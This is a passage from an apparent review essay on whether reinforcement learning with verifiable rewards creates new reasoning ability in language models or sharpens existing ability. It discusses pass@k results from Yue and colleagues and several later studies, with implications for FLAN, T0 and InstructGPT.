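Gekhman and colleagues sampled 170 answers per question to test what a base model can produce in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to reasoning.

They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The model writes a long solution, a program checks the final answer, and a correct one earns a reward. No human raters or reward model take part. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts on a problem are correct, the estimated chance that k of them include a success is

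1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 4 correct attempts out of 256, a user who tries 16 times has a 23% chance of seeing one.

Training can raise a model's score on the usual test, which allows one try per problem, while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

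Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of university science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. The table shows one of their own training runs, on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Problems | Tries | Base | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
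|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 1 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 256 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Omni-MATH, new | 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| Omni-MATH, new | 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH500 | 1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| MATH500 | 256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently overtake the trained ones is too strong for these numbers. On MATH500, all six training algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model at 256 tries, and on the new Omni-MATH problems three of the six did. It is safer to say that training multiplied the one-try score and left the many-tries score about the same, until long training lowered it.

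The problems solved are also nearly the same ones. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and only one of these was beyond the starting model. (For programming, the "base" was already instruction-tuned, so that comparison isolates the reinforcement learning only.)

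Lucky guesses could inflate a score that allows many tries, as with the five mayoral candidates. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest school problems, which a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had a valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Programs that must pass a set of tests are almost impossible to guess.

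Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did make one model better than its base version at every number of tries. DeepSeek tuned a Qwen mathematics model of 7 billion parameters on long solutions written by its much stronger DeepSeek-R1. As Li and Liu point out, imitation can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, if the examples contain that behaviour. Imitating ChatGPT's conversations did not do this for the small models that Gudibande and colleagues tuned. Worked solutions to hard problems show much more of the method than chat replies do.

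### Evidence that reinforcement learning can go further

Several later studies disagree with Yue and colleagues or limit their conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and reports that a fair number the base model had failed in 256 tries became solvable, while others stopped being solved and increasingly offset the gain. Some of this movement may be chance, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of showing no success in 256 tries and could easily show one in the next 256. In a second, more convincing experiment, the team trained only on the problems with the lowest success rate, and the trained model solved more problems than the base model did at 256 tries on both tests.

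*KARL* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching through documents. It reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result in two tries beat the base model's best in sixteen. Searching takes many steps that depend on one another, and Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that training with repeated interaction might produce new abilities. But sixteen tries is few, and the base model might have caught up at 256.

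The starting point for reinforcement learning matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, and the model's score on school mathematics rose both with one try per problem and with 32. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what the model could already do. ProRL, a 2025 study cited in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), argued that very long training lets a model solve some problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling.

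However, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues in a single run on Qwen3-14B. After training, the one-try score rose by 2.1 points, but the score at 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Both changes are small, and the trained model seems to have run at lower numerical precision than the base model, which could account for some of the fall.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the most plausible way to reconcile these results. In its experiments, which controlled what pretraining covered, reinforcement learning raised the score at 128 tries only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming tests well, so studies that use them tend to find sharpening. Qu similarly concludes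 that the answer depends on the state of the base model.

### How this bears on FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT

None of the three projects trained on automatically checked answers, so the sampling studies concern a different and more intensive kind of training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 256,000 outputs and a reward model. Yue and colleagues' longest run used about 460,000 attempts (128 problems per step, eight attempts each, for 450 steps), and each attempt could be 8,192 tokens long, four times GPT-3's context window. They also found that penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point lowered its score at 128 tries. InstructGPT's training included such a penalty, so it was probably even less likely to create new abilities.

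Chen and colleagues' experiment is the closest to InstructGPT, because Meta made Llama 2's chat version with supervised tuning and human feedback. They recovered much of the change without touching the inner layers, with mathematics the main exception. Gekhman and colleagues' warning also applies, because OpenAI trained on its contractors' demonstrations for 16 passes, and PaLM 2-S started to lose accuracy after five to ten. InstructGPT still invented less material than GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt supplied the information, but those tasks don't test recall.

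The mathematics curve is a weaker objection to the claim about FLAN and T0 than it looks. That claim concerns tasks left out of the tuning, while Raghavendra and colleagues tuned and tested on the same task. In their closest equivalent, they tuned a model on general requests and tested it on IFEval, and ten times as many examples raised its score by only about a tenth. But T0 was tuned on 25 billion tokens, far more than they used, which leaves more room for added ability.

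Repeated sampling also can't show whether a base model could already do natural language inference. A model that guesses at random between two answers is right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so every base model would pass. It would be better to search for prompts that raise the base model's accuracy, or to use a task in which the model has to write out its reasoning.

### Elicitation and addition by kind of task

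The evidence suggests that fine-tuning draws out existing ability in tone, format, refusals, ordinary requests and recall of facts from the pretraining text. The same appears true of familiar kinds of mathematics and programming problems, at least in base models from 2024 onwards, which solve most of these problems when given enough attempts.

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning adds ability when the tuning data contain something that pretraining did not supply. Examples include solutions written by a stronger model and recent facts, although models learn these facts slowly and doing so can damage what they already knew. Long tasks with many dependent steps, such as searching through documents, are probably another example when pretraining covered them thinly. Combining familiar skills in a new order also seems to require some added ability, since two of Qu's three models stayed at zero.

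For school mathematics in older or smaller models, it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning adds ability. Yue and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B caught up with the trained version after many tries. Raghavendra and colleagues' table covers a closely related model, so this result suggests that much of that model's rise from 36% to 62% was latent. It is less clear that the gain was latent in Llama-2-7B, which started at 3.7% in Chen and colleagues' test. Giving both base models a few hundred tries at each problem would show how much of the gain they could already reach.
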